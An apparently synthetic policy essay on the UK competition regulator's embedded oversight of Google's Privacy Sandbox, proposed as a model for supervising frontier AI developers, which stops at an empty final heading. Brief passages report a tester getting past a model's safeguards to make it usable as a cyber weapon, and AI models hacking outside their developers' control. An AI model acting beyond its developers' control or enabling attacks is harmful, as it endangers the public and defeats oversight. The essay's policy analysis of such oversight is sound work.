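# A Regulator Inside a Company's Technical Redesign: The Google Privacy Sandbox Case as a Template for Overseeing Frontier AI

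## The Chrome cookie case and the question it raises for AI

The Privacy Sandbox was Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser and replace some of their functions with new browser tools. Third-party cookies are small files that let advertising firms recognise the same browser on different websites. From February 2022 to October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, supervised the plan while Google's engineers were still developing it. It did so under commitments, which are promises from a company that become legally binding once the regulator accepts them. The CMA accepted Google's commitments instead of deciding whether the company had broken the law.

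In July 2024 Google dropped its plan to remove cookies, and in April 2025 it dropped a substitute plan to ask each user to choose, so the CMA never had to rule on the removal. The CMA (2025) released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025 because its concerns were about a removal that was no longer planned.

The case is relevant to AI because the companies that train the most capable models also make important design choices in private, long before outsiders can examine the product.

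### What a third-party cookie does

A cookie is a small text file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. On the next visit, the browser sends the file back so that the site can recognise it and, for example, keep track of what is in a shopping basket. Cookies from the site the user is visiting are called first-party cookies. Most pages also load pieces from elsewhere, such as images, social media buttons or adverts, and the firms that supply them can set their own cookies, which are called third-party cookies.

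Suppose a woman reads a review of hiking boots on a newspaper's site, and an advertising firm supplies the adverts on that page. When her browser fetches the advert, the firm stores a cookie containing the number 48213. In the evening she opens a weather site that uses the same firm. Her browser fetches another advert and sends the number back. The firm can now tell that this is the browser that was looking at boots, though it need not know her name, and it can offer an outdoor shop the chance to advertise to her beside the forecast. The newspaper and the weather site have exchanged nothing. (In the CMA's *Appendix G*, a technical annex to its 2020 study of online advertising, officials explain the same mechanism with two sites and one tracker.)

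When this happens across thousands of sites, the firm builds up a browsing history from which it can guess the person's interests. Advertisers also used third-party cookies in less visible ways, to check whether somebody who saw an advert later bought the product, limit how often one person saw it, and spot fraud.

Publishers, meaning anyone who runs a site and sells advertising space on it, depended on all this because intermediary firms auction much of that space while the page loads, and bidders pay more for a browser they know something about. Google measured how much more in the summer of 2019 by switching cookies off for a random fraction of the traffic of 500 publishers around the world. Schuh (2019), in *Building a more private web*, reported that publishers' funding fell by an average of 52%. The CMA obtained UK data from a Google experiment of that summer and reanalysed it, correcting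 for problems in how the sample was put together. Thornton, Jenkins and colleagues (2020), in *Opening the Black Box*, put the loss at around 70%.

Both numbers were measured while cookies still worked on other pages, so an advertiser who could not identify a browser on one page could spend the money elsewhere. If cookies had disappeared everywhere, some of that money would presumably have come back, for instance through adverts matched to the subject of the page, so neither number forecasts what publishers would have lost. Thornton and colleagues warned for this reason that their figure was a short-run one. The 70% measures how badly a publisher fares when it can no longer recognise browsers but its competitors still can, which is close to what publishers feared from Google.

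### Google as browser owner and advertising seller

Chrome accounted for about 49% of page views in the UK in each year from 2019 to 2021, according to the CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022). Apple's Safari, the next largest browser, had about a third. Chrome's share understated its importance to advertisers, because Safari and Mozilla's Firefox had already started to block third-party cookies and Chrome was the main browser where they still worked.

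Google was also the largest seller of online advertising in the country. It had more than 90% of search advertising, and it owned YouTube. Ad space on other companies' sites was sold by auction, and Google ran tools for both buyers and sellers. The CMA estimated that 50% to 60% of the value of purchases passed through Google's buying tools, and a similar share of sales through its selling tools. Google's software also delivered more than 90% of the adverts handled by specialist publisher ad servers. So a change that Chrome's engineers made to protect privacy would affect what Google's advertising rivals could sell, and Google's own advertising business stood to gain.

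The CMA had three concerns about what Google could do with this position if nobody supervised the change. The broadest was that rivals would lose a kind of tracking that Google would keep. Removing third-party cookies does not affect first-party cookies, and Google has unusually many first-party services. A person signed in to a Google account could search for something on a laptop and, if they had consented, see related adverts on YouTube on their phone, with no third-party cookie involved. Google told the CMA that it made extremely limited use of such data when bidding for space on other companies' sites. This did not reassure the CMA, because the limit was a company policy that Google could change, and Google had loosened a similar policy before.

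The CMA also worried about self-preferencing, meaning that Google might design or run the new tools to favour its own advertising businesses. The plan moved work from advertising firms into the browser. Under a proposal called Topics, Chrome would infer a user's interests from their browsing and pass a few of them to advertisers. Another tool would run the auction for an advert on the user's own device, and a third would report whether adverts had led to purchases. Google's advertising arm would compete under rules that its browser arm wrote and administered. By early 2022, Google had softened some of this. Bidders in the on-device auction could run their own code on their own servers, for example, and Google had said that outsiders might maintain the list of topics. The CMA still kept the concern open because the designs could change again.

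The CMA also thought Chrome's users might get too little choice. Some people want no tracking, while others would accept it in return for more relevant adverts. Firefox and Safari blocked third-party cookies by default but let users turn the blocking off, and Google had not decided whether Chrome would also let users turn it off.

These were preliminary views. The CMA never found that Google had broken the law, and Google did not admit wrongdoing by offering commitments. Stopping the plan was not clearly the right answer either. Tracking across sites raised questions under data protection law, so the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advised the CMA throughout. A bad version of the Privacy Sandbox could have given Google more of the advertising market, but abandoning it would have left the tracking in place. The outcome therefore depended heavily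 on details that Google had yet to settle.

### From the first announcement to binding commitments

Justin Schuh, then Chrome's director of engineering, announced the Privacy Sandbox on 22 August 2019 as an effort to develop open standards for a more private web. He argued that simply blocking cookies, as other browsers had, would cut publishers' income and push trackers towards fingerprinting. Fingerprinting recognises a device by details such as its installed fonts, so users cannot delete a fingerprint as they can a cookie.

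On 14 January 2020, Google said in the Chromium Blog post *Building a more private web* that it intended to phase out third-party cookies within two years, once the new tools met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers. It did not name anyone outside Google who would decide whether the tools met those needs.

That autumn the CMA received complaints that Google was abusing a dominant position, including one from Marketers for an Open Web, a group of newspaper publishers and technology companies. In November 2020 the group also asked the CMA to impose temporary restrictions on Google. The CMA had already been discussing the plan with Google and the ICO, and on 7 January 2021 it moved those discussions into a formal investigation. In a press release the next day, the CMA said the investigation would give the existing work a framework and, potentially, a legal basis for whatever solution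 emerged.

The CMA sent Google a summary of its concerns on 12 February 2021. Google submitted draft commitments on 31 March and made a formal offer on 28 May. On 11 June the CMA published its *Notice of intention to accept commitments offered by Google* (2021) and asked for comments. The offer already gave the CMA a role in designing the tests and barred Google from self-preferencing. It also included a standstill period, under which Google would have to wait at least 60 days after telling the CMA it planned to remove cookies before removing them.

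The CMA received 45 written responses from 41 respondents. Most welcomed the offer, but almost all of them wanted additions or changes. Google offered a revised version on 19 November 2021. According to the case page for the CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*, the revisions included a more open process for development and testing, clearer limits on Google's internal use of data, and a way for the CMA to check that Google kept to any fix the two had agreed. A second consultation drew 29 responses and led only to small clarifications. The CMA accepted the commitments for a six-year term on 11 February 2022.

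Google had meanwhile postponed the removal of cookies from 2022 to 2023, as Silicon Republic's *Google’s plan to remove third-party cookies gets UK watchdog approval* noted. On 25 January 2022 it also replaced FLoC, its original proposal for targeting adverts by interest, with Topics. When the CMA agreed to supervise the plan, Topics, one of its central parts, had been public for less than three weeks.

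### What embedded oversight means

Embedded oversight means supervising a design while the company is still making it. The regulator sees proposals and test plans before they are final, raises objections while the company can still easily act on them, and has some power to delay the last step. The company still does the designing. In *The path forward with the Privacy Sandbox*, Google stressed the flexibility that the commitments left it, and the CMA was careful not to imply that it approved of Google's aims by accepting them. The CMA (2022) said its new job was to oversee the "design, development and ultimate implementation" of the plan. It also saw the job as a trial run for its Digital Markets Unit, which it expected to take on such work in future.

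Under licensing, a company brings a finished or nearly finished product to the regulator, which decides whether the company may put it into use. That requires a product to judge and a standard to judge it by. In February 2022 the Privacy Sandbox had neither, because all its tools were unfinished and nobody had agreed how well they had to work. A licensing decision can also come too late. The CMA believed that Google's announcements alone were already affecting competition, because advertisers, publishers and advertising firms had begun to rearrange their businesses around the removal of third-party cookies, which was still years off. Refusing a licence at the end would not have undone those changes.

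A periodic audit compares what a company has done with a set of rules. This suits repeated conduct, such as accounting or the handling of personal data, but it is less useful for a series of one-off design decisions, each of which limits the next. Competition law ordinarily punishes companies after the fact, which lets the authority look at real effects instead of predictions. But a newspaper that loses most of its advertising income may not survive until the case ends.

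In practice these methods mix. The standstill period worked somewhat like a licence, since Google could not remove cookies without first giving the CMA time to object. An outside monitor did something like an audit. The CMA could reopen its investigation if Google broke its commitments or circumstances changed, so some threat of punishment remained. The Google arrangement added to these methods by involving the CMA in the years before the final decision.

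### The information gap, in advertising and in AI

Google invited companies to discuss its proposals at the World Wide Web Consortium, where the industry agrees technical standards for the web, and included some of their suggestions in later designs. But several companies told the CMA that these discussions were limited and very technical, and that they did not know what criteria Google would use to judge the tools, and some called parts of the plan a black box.

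FLoC shows what they meant. In January 2021 Google stated that advertisers using it could expect at least 95% of the conversions (purchases or other results they were paying for) per dollar that they got with cookies. Some companies objected that Google had not published enough evidence for others to assess such claims. A year later, after more industry criticism, Google dropped FLoC. The CMA attributed the distrust partly to this lack of information and partly to Google's commercial interest in the outcome. It seems to have taken both to cause the distrust, since people will often take a disinterested expert's word, and they can check an interested party's figures if they have the data.

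Frontier AI development, the work of building the most capable general-purpose AI models, has both features. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train a model on vast amounts of text and other data, train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, test it, and then launch it. They decide which behaviour to reward, which dangerous abilities to test for, what result would delay a launch, and how freely their own staff may use the model before then.

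Most people outside an AI company see only the launched model and whatever the company publishes about its tests. They can question the model as much as they like and still not learn how earlier versions behaved, which tests the company left out, or how hard the testers tried to make the model misbehave. The company also earns money by launching. Someone who reads that a new model has passed its developer's safety tests is in much the same position as an advertising firm looking at the 95% figure in January 2021.

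The Chrome case resembles frontier AI in that the company knows more than the regulator, but the harms differ. A publisher's losses appear in its revenue, and the CMA's staff could recalculate them from Google's own records. Nobody keeps comparable records of the chance that a model will help someone attack a power grid. The CMA dealt with its information gap by getting involved in the design process before the important decisions were final. The question for AI is whether a public body could do the same at a frontier developer, and whether it would learn enough, early enough, to change what the company builds.

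## Getting a company to accept binding oversight

The CMA gained a role in Google's design process through a procedure that requires the company's consent. Google consented while under investigation, so its willingness is debatable. For frontier AI, the question is whether any authority can put a developer in a similar position.

### The bargain under the Competition Act

The procedure for accepting commitments is in sections 31A to 31E of the Competition Act 1998, which ministers added in 2004. The CMA must first open an investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of competition law. Until the CMA rules on whether there was a breach, the company may offer to do certain things or to refrain from them. The CMA can accept an offer that addresses its concerns and refuse one that does not, but it cannot impose commitments of its own.

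Accepting commitments also limits the regulator. Under section 31B, the CMA had to stop investigating Google's plan and could not rule on whether it was unlawful. The CMA also gave up interim measures, the temporary orders that Marketers for an Open Web had requested. It can impose these when it must act urgently to prevent significant damage or protect the public interest, but it never decided whether Google's plan met that test. Instead, it got the standstill period, which would leave time to reopen the case and issue an order then.

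The CMA could reopen its investigation if it had reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances had materially changed, or to suspect that Google had broken a commitment or that the information behind the deal was incomplete, false or misleading. Suspicion on reasonable grounds is a fairly low bar. But if the CMA had gone on to issue a ruling or an interim order, section 31B would have treated the commitments as released from that day. The CMA would have lost its monitor, its regular reports and its say over the tests just as it used its strongest power, so reopening was a last resort.

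If Google committed an ordinary breach without a reasonable excuse, section 31E let the CMA ask a court to order Google to put things right. In 2022 the CMA could not fine a company simply for breaking a commitment. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 changed this by letting the CMA fine a company up to 5% of its turnover, or up to 5% of its daily turnover for each day the breach continues. The part of the Act that contains this power was in force by January 2025, according to *A New Legal Dawn for Big Tech in the UK* (Henderson Chambers, 2025).

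### Why Google agreed

Google's reasons are partly a matter of inference, but its legal position would have pushed most companies the same way.

The CMA could act without new rules about browsers because the UK had already banned abuse of a dominant position for two decades. It could demand documents and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for an abuse. If the CMA had found against Google, rivals could also have relied on that finding when suing for damages.

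The CMA had a credible case as well. Its 2020 study of online advertising had already raised concerns that the Privacy Sandbox could reduce publishers' income and entrench Google's market power. The CMA did not need to be sure of winning, because the risk of losing gave Google a reason to accept binding oversight.

Google also agreed because the commitments gave it a safer way to remove cookies. It had told the advertising industry that it would remove them, and if it had gone ahead during the investigation, the CMA might have ordered it to stop halfway. This was probably Google's strongest reason to agree, but also the least durable, since the CMA's leverage depended on Google still wanting to remove cookies.

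Google remained under pressure after its first offer. After the first consultation, it agreed to extend the commitments to six years and to accept a monitoring trustee, an outside body approved by the CMA that would check compliance. It also extended the agreed testing from the replacements for cookies to every proposal that could be measured. The CMA's *Notice of intention to accept modified commitments offered by Google* (2021) lists these among eight sets of changes. Google could have refused them, but the CMA could then have rejected its offer and continued investigating.

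### The European Union's version

For a frontier AI developer, the equivalent of removing cookies is launching a model. The European Commission has the power most like the CMA's, under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. It can require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission acts, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the provider of a model with systemic risk (the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models) offers measures to reduce that risk, the Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

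The Commission can do what the CMA did: accept commitments a company offers, make them binding and close the matter, while holding a coercive power in reserve. But it faces tighter conditions. To demand measures against a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation of the model that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", whereas the CMA could begin with a reasonable suspicion. The commitments must also be measures to reduce a systemic risk. An outside monitor or a set of agreed tests might qualify, but a company could argue from the wording that they don't.

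It is unclear whether the Commission has yet made any developer's commitments binding. The Act gave it enforcement powers over these models only from 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before then, it had obtained some access by asking. On 1 June it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had worried governments since April, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The approaching powers may have helped, though that is a guess. A developer that dislikes the Commission's terms can also launch outside Europe first.

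### Executive orders and export controls in the United States

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs several agencies to set up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before launch (Akin Gump, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*). The order disclaims any authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that the order created the basic structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

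Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the department was most likely relying on export control rules, which let it impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without public consultation. On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos 5 for named partners, and four days later it lifted the restrictions on both models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the sequence as flip-flopping.

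The two sides disagreed about what had happened. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a partner both sides trusted had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor weaknesses, already known to the government and shared by other companies' public models. There was no published standard for settling the dispute.

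The legal basis was doubtful too. Export rules traditionally cover things that leave the country, such as chips or a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up). A foreign customer who types questions into a model running on American servers receives neither. As Rozenshtein pointed out, the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law was inadequate. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also found the export rules a strained fit.

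Even so, the order seems to have influenced other companies. On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly, which it said was at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning Center for American Progress argued that the framework was now voluntary in name only. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the free-market R Street Institute likewise called the order to Anthropic the mandatory preclearance that the president had just disclaimed.

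By the summer of 2026, an American developer could not safely plan a major launch without the government's approval. Google had been in much the same position, but it knew which law it might have broken, could read the CMA's concerns, and could negotiate over a text that anyone could inspect. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explained that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing to obtain it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered by the framework among the unknowns. Pressure of this kind can delay a launch, but it is a poor basis for years of supervised design work because neither the company nor the public can tell what would count as compliance.

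### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety pledges. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the president's AI task force in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

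These pledges have no legal force. CBS News covered them under the headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire one on 30 December, receive no useful findings for a year and still have met its own deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation. That would bring it closer to the Google commitments, though someone would still have to decide what the auditors check and who reads their findings.

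### State laws, bills in Congress and UK law

California has gone further than Washington in making a developer's own promises enforceable. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the company can write and revise the framework without an official's approval. The equivalent in the Privacy Sandbox case would have been for Google to draft its commitments alone, with the CMA able only to sue if Google ignored them. The fine is also small for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing.

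New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Federal legislation could override both laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a list of priorities for AI legislation that included preempting state laws, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues described in *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

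Congress has several proposals before it but has enacted none. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act on 4 June. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act followed later in the summer, the latter in response to hacks by AI models acting outside their developers' control, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law would supply much of what the June order to Anthropic lacked, and it would give developers a reason to offer commitments before a dispute led to a restriction.

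In the UK, the CMA could use section 31A against an AI company only if it suspected a breach of competition law. A developer that used its model to favour its own products might be in breach. Building a model that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers is not an abuse of a dominant position, even though the model is dangerous. The CMA's newer powers over the largest digital companies also depend on market power. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Fines and Penalties Summary Table* lists fines of up to 10% of global turnover under these powers. The government's AI Security Institute tests models for safety by agreement with the developers.

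### Whether voluntary pledges are enough

Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Pledges are quicker to put in place than binding commitments. The accord went from signature to dated tasks in just over two months, while the CMA took 13 months from opening its investigation to accepting Google's commitments, even though it had a statute to work with. Pledges can also cover practices that nobody yet knows how to define in law.

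Competition does not always lead a company to loosen the limits it sets for itself. Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) makes the usual objection that a company that keeps its own limits risks falling behind, so a rational company will loosen them. But in early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It kept those terms at considerable cost, as President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

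But Anthropic had chosen that limit itself. In June, if Sacks's account is right, the government asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, and it refused because it did not think the fault was serious. Anthropic may have been right, but a system of pledges can resolve such a disagreement only if one side gives in, and disagreements about whether a model is safe enough to launch matter most.

Google's case allows a closer comparison, because Google made one promise first as a company policy and then as a binding commitment. The policy limited Google's use of data from its own services to bid for advertising space elsewhere, but it failed to reassure the CMA. The final commitments replaced it with a legal duty not to combine data from specified sources to target or measure adverts. The duty was to apply once cookies had gone, when Google's rivals would have lost their own tracking and Google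 would have had most to gain from loosening the policy. Google never removed the cookies, so the duty was never tested.

The history of AI pledges also gives some reason for doubt. In 2023 AI companies promised the Biden administration that both outsiders and their own staff would probe their models for dangers. The companies intended these pledges to last until regulations on the same issues took effect, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Three years later Congress had passed no such law, and companies were again promising to bring in outsiders.

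One way to hold a company to its word under American law is through the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deceptive business practices. In 2026 the agency signalled that it would use this power against companies that secretly steer their models' answers, as Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) noted. It might treat a false statement about a safety audit the same way. But the power would not stop a company from openly dropping a pledge, because that deceives nobody.

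Pledges are probably enough to get a safety team formed or an auditor hired, since these cost a frontier developer little. They are much less likely to make a company hold back a finished model while a competitor launches. For that, some authority needs a legal power that the company would rather bargain with than face. In December 2026 the candidates were these:

| Who could bind | Whom | On what ground | Penalty | Status |
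|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA, under the Competition Act | A company under investigation that offers commitments | Suspected breach of competition law | Court order; fine of up to 5% of turnover | In force; does not cover safety as such |
| European Commission, under Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious and substantiated concern about that risk | Restriction or recall of the model; fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Enforceable since August 2026; use of binding commitments unclear |
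| US Commerce Department, under export controls | Anthropic in June 2026; possibly others | National security | Loss of the right to serve foreign nationals | Lifted after 18 days; legal basis disputed |
| US agencies, under Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | The developer's agreement | None in the order | Framework unpublished |
| White House, under the September accord | Six signatory companies | The companies' own pledges | None | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
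| California's attorney general | The largest frontier developers | Breach of the state's disclosure rules or of the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York State | The largest frontier developers | Breach of the RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| US government, under bills in Congress | Frontier developers | Depends on the bill | Depends on the bill | Not law |

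## Writing commitments for a design that is not finished

A company that accepts binding oversight still has to agree with the regulator on what it must do. Because the Privacy Sandbox was unfinished, Google and the CMA fixed a purpose for the project and a procedure for arguing about it, and left almost all the engineering open. In 39 numbered paragraphs and three annexes, Google (2022) promised a good deal about which factors it would consider and how long it would wait, but little about what its tools would do.

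This kept the text applicable as the design changed. The November 2021 draft listed FLoC among the tools it covered. When Google replaced FLoC with Topics two months later, it only had to change a name in an annex, and the definitions already covered successor technologies. A detailed promise about how FLoC should group users would have been obsolete before it took effect.

### The purpose and the design criteria

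Under paragraph 7, the commitments were meant to address the CMA's three concerns, about rivals' loss of tracking, self-preferencing and users' choice. That purpose was the standard for judging whether Google had done enough and, in practice, for ending the oversight, since the CMA generally releases a company only when the concerns behind its commitments no longer arise.

Some respondents to the consultations wanted paragraph 7 to name publishers, and others wanted it to mention the uncertainty that Google's announcements had caused. The CMA replied that the paragraph was a short summary, that its decision set out the concerns in full, and that leaving something out of the summary gave Google no loophole.

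Paragraph 8 contains the design criteria, five factors that Google had to take into account whenever it designed, implemented or evaluated a tool:

- the effect on privacy, and compliance with data protection principles
- the effect on competition in digital advertising, especially between Google and other companies
- the effect on publishers and advertisers, including publishers' revenue and advertisers' costs
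- the effect on users, including the relevance of adverts and control over personal data
- technical feasibility, complexity and cost for Google

These factors conflict. If Chrome delays its reports on which adverts led to purchases and makes them less precise, individuals become harder to trace, but advertisers also find it harder to know which newspaper's readers are buying. Paragraph 8 gives the factors no weights, and several respondents asked what "taking into account" obliged Google to do. The CMA answered that it should be able to exercise its discretion "fully and freely" in any later assessment.

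Two years later, the CMA (2024) had to clarify in a quarterly report that the commitments did not guarantee that publishers and advertisers would lose no revenue. Google had to keep the loss as small as possible, while also considering privacy and the legitimate aim of reducing tracking across sites. In 2022, neither a publisher nor Google could have worked out from paragraph 8 whether a tool that improved privacy but cut the publisher's income by a tenth would comply. Google's uncertainty probably gave the CMA more leverage in the monthly meetings.

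The last criterion drew two objections. The first was that it counted only Google's costs, although thousands of other companies would have to rebuild their systems. The CMA said it would consider those costs under the competition criterion. The second came from an industry association, which wanted to delete technical feasibility because Google could reject any design that helped its rivals by calling it infeasible. The CMA kept technical feasibility and relied on a general ban on evasion, in paragraph 33, to prevent abuse.

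### Twenty working days to resolve a concern

Under paragraph 17, Google had to meet the CMA at least once a month until it removed cookies, tell the CMA about material changes without being asked, and work "without delay" to resolve the CMA's concerns. If a concern was still unresolved 20 working days after the CMA had put it in writing, the CMA could reopen its investigation. The same period applied if Google and the CMA could not agree on how to run a test.

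Google did not have to stop the disputed work during those 20 days. One industry association pointed out that Google could introduce a harmful change and continue with it for at least four weeks before the CMA could act. Two respondents wanted Google to resolve every concern before continuing. The CMA declined, saying that looser timing left room for discussion. It added that Google would not decide which changes were material or whether it had cooperated.

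By January 2024, nearly two years into the arrangement, the CMA had not served any written notices of this kind, although the same report listed competition concerns about many of the tools. It was pursuing those concerns through the softer duty to work together. The record fits two explanations. The threat of a notice may have been enough to keep Google talking, or the CMA may have been reluctant to set a deadline when its only recourse at the end was to reopen the case and put the whole arrangement at risk.

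### The standstill period

Paragraphs 19 to 22 covered the most important step, the removal of third-party cookies. The CMA could extend Google's 60-day wait to 120 days. Google also had to test the new tools, both individually and together, before giving notice of the removal.

Even the word "removal" had to be defined carefully. Google's first offer defined it as ending support for third-party cookies or clearing them more often than every 30 days. Respondents pointed out that Chrome could make the cookies much less useful by clearing them every 31 days, without triggering the standstill. Google then raised the threshold to 90 days.

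During the standstill, the CMA planned to consult publicly, meet companies to test their evidence, and assess the tools individually and together against the design criteria. It would consult the ICO before telling Google about any remaining concerns. Google would then offer assurances about what it would or would not do, and the CMA would monitor those assurances after the cookies were removed.

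The commitments did not give the CMA a veto. In January 2024, the CMA told the industry that Google "cannot proceed" with the removal until it had resolved the concerns. Later in the same report, the CMA said more precisely that it could oppose the removal in principle and would expect to reopen its investigation if Google went ahead. The commitments would not have stopped Google on the 121st day. The CMA would have needed a temporary order, and for that it first had to show that circumstances had materially changed.

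An industry association objected that if Google did exactly what it had been announcing since 2020, it was unclear what would count as a change of circumstances. In paragraph 22, Google agreed in advance that a failure to resolve the CMA's concerns during the standstill would give the CMA reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances had changed. The CMA also recorded that it was accepting the commitments on the expectation that Google would resolve such concerns, so a failure to do so would itself be a change. The association thought a company could not waive a condition that Parliament had set. The CMA disagreed, and no court has had to decide the question.

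Some respondents also wanted the standstill period to last at least 120 days. Others wanted six months, including a small advertising firm that said it had too few staff to run its own tests in 60 days. The CMA thought 120 days was enough because it would already know the tools well by then. It also worried about delaying technology that might improve privacy.

Only Google could start the standstill period, which it did by giving the CMA notice. Several respondents wanted to add conditions, such as successful market tests or the CMA's approval of the final tools, but the CMA preferred a single clear trigger. The CMA said that if Google had given notice the day after the commitments took effect, it could have treated that as a breach or a material change.

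One industry association raised the opposite possibility, that Google might never give notice. The CMA thought this unlikely, given how publicly Google had committed itself to removing cookies. If it did happen, the CMA said, the commitments would be "devoid of purpose" and it would consider releasing them. In January 2024, the standstill had not begun and Google still planned to remove cookies in the second half of the year. Google abandoned the removal in July, so the standstill never began and the CMA never made the final assessment it had spent more than two years preparing for.

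### Limits on data, self-preferencing and evasion

Three paragraphs restricted how Google's advertising business could use personal data. Paragraphs 25 and 26 barred it from tracking people for advertising with their Chrome browsing history or with data from Google Analytics, a tool that other sites use to measure their traffic. Paragraph 27 barred it from using data from Google's own services, or data about what people did on unrelated sites, for adverts on other companies' sites. If a Nike advert appeared on the New York Times site, for instance, Google could use what the reader had done on those two companies' sites but not on the Guardian's.

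Google could still use a person's searches to choose adverts on YouTube. Ten respondents to the second consultation said the limits on Google's use of its own data were too weak. The CMA accepted the limits, reasoning that rivals would not be at a disadvantage if the new tools worked as well as cookies. If the tools did not, the CMA could demand stricter separation of data before Google removed cookies.

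An industry association asked for all three limits to apply from the day the CMA accepted the commitments, instead of only after Google removed third-party cookies. The CMA refused because it was concerned about Google's advantage once the cookies were gone. The refusal was consistent with that concern, but it meant that the limits, which were the most precise promises in the document, never took effect, because Google kept the cookies.

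The rules against discrimination, in paragraphs 30 and 31, applied from the first day. Google could not design or run the tools in a way that distorted competition by favouring its own advertising products. When Chrome withdrew a function from other advertising firms, Google's advertising business had to lose it too. Google also promised that, before the removal, it would not change the terms of its main advertising tools to restrict customers' use of rival tracking technologies, except in exceptional circumstances or where the law required it. These duties are easier to check than the design criteria. An outsider can find out whether Google's advertising servers still receive a signal that other firms have lost, but Google takes the design criteria into account largely in meetings, which are harder to observe.

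Paragraph 33 barred Google from circumventing the commitments, directly or indirectly, by action or omission. The CMA used this sentence to answer at least five objections. It said, for example, that Google would be in breach if it relabelled a product to take it outside the commitments, or used a successor to Google Analytics to get round the limit on Analytics data. A broad clause like this means the drafters don't have to anticipate every evasion. But it cannot add duties that the commitments do not contain, and Google soon announced a plan that they did not cover.

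### Android and the user prompt

On 16 February 2022, five days after the CMA accepted the commitments, Google announced a Privacy Sandbox for Android, with plans for similar changes to advertising in apps. During the first consultation, a publisher had asked for the data limits to cover mobile phones. The CMA had correctly noted that the Chrome proposals did not affect Android's advertising identifiers, and said the limits therefore did not need to cover advertising in apps.

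Google said it would voluntarily apply the principles of the commitments to Android, although they were legally binding only for Chrome, and the CMA said it would monitor the work closely. According to AdExchanger's *Does The UK’s CMA Have Authority Over The Android Privacy Sandbox?*, the original complainants, by then called Movement for an Open Web, doubted that Google would keep that promise. The CMA confirmed in 2025 that Android had been outside its investigation. The drafters had defined the scope of the commitments by listing Chrome's proposals, which left out a parallel project at the same company with the same conflict of interest.

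The user prompt that Google proposed in July 2024 exposed another weakness in the commitments. On a plain reading, the prompt did not count as "removal", because Chrome would still support the cookies and would not clear them more often. The standstill and the data limits might therefore never have applied, even if most users had turned the cookies off. The CMA said its concerns remained and began to consider changes to the commitments, but Google dropped the prompt nine months after proposing it.

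The commitments' purpose and design criteria still made sense when Google changed its plan. The timing provisions held up less well because they depended on one named event. Anyone drafting similar commitments for AI should choose that event carefully.

### What should start the clock at an AI developer

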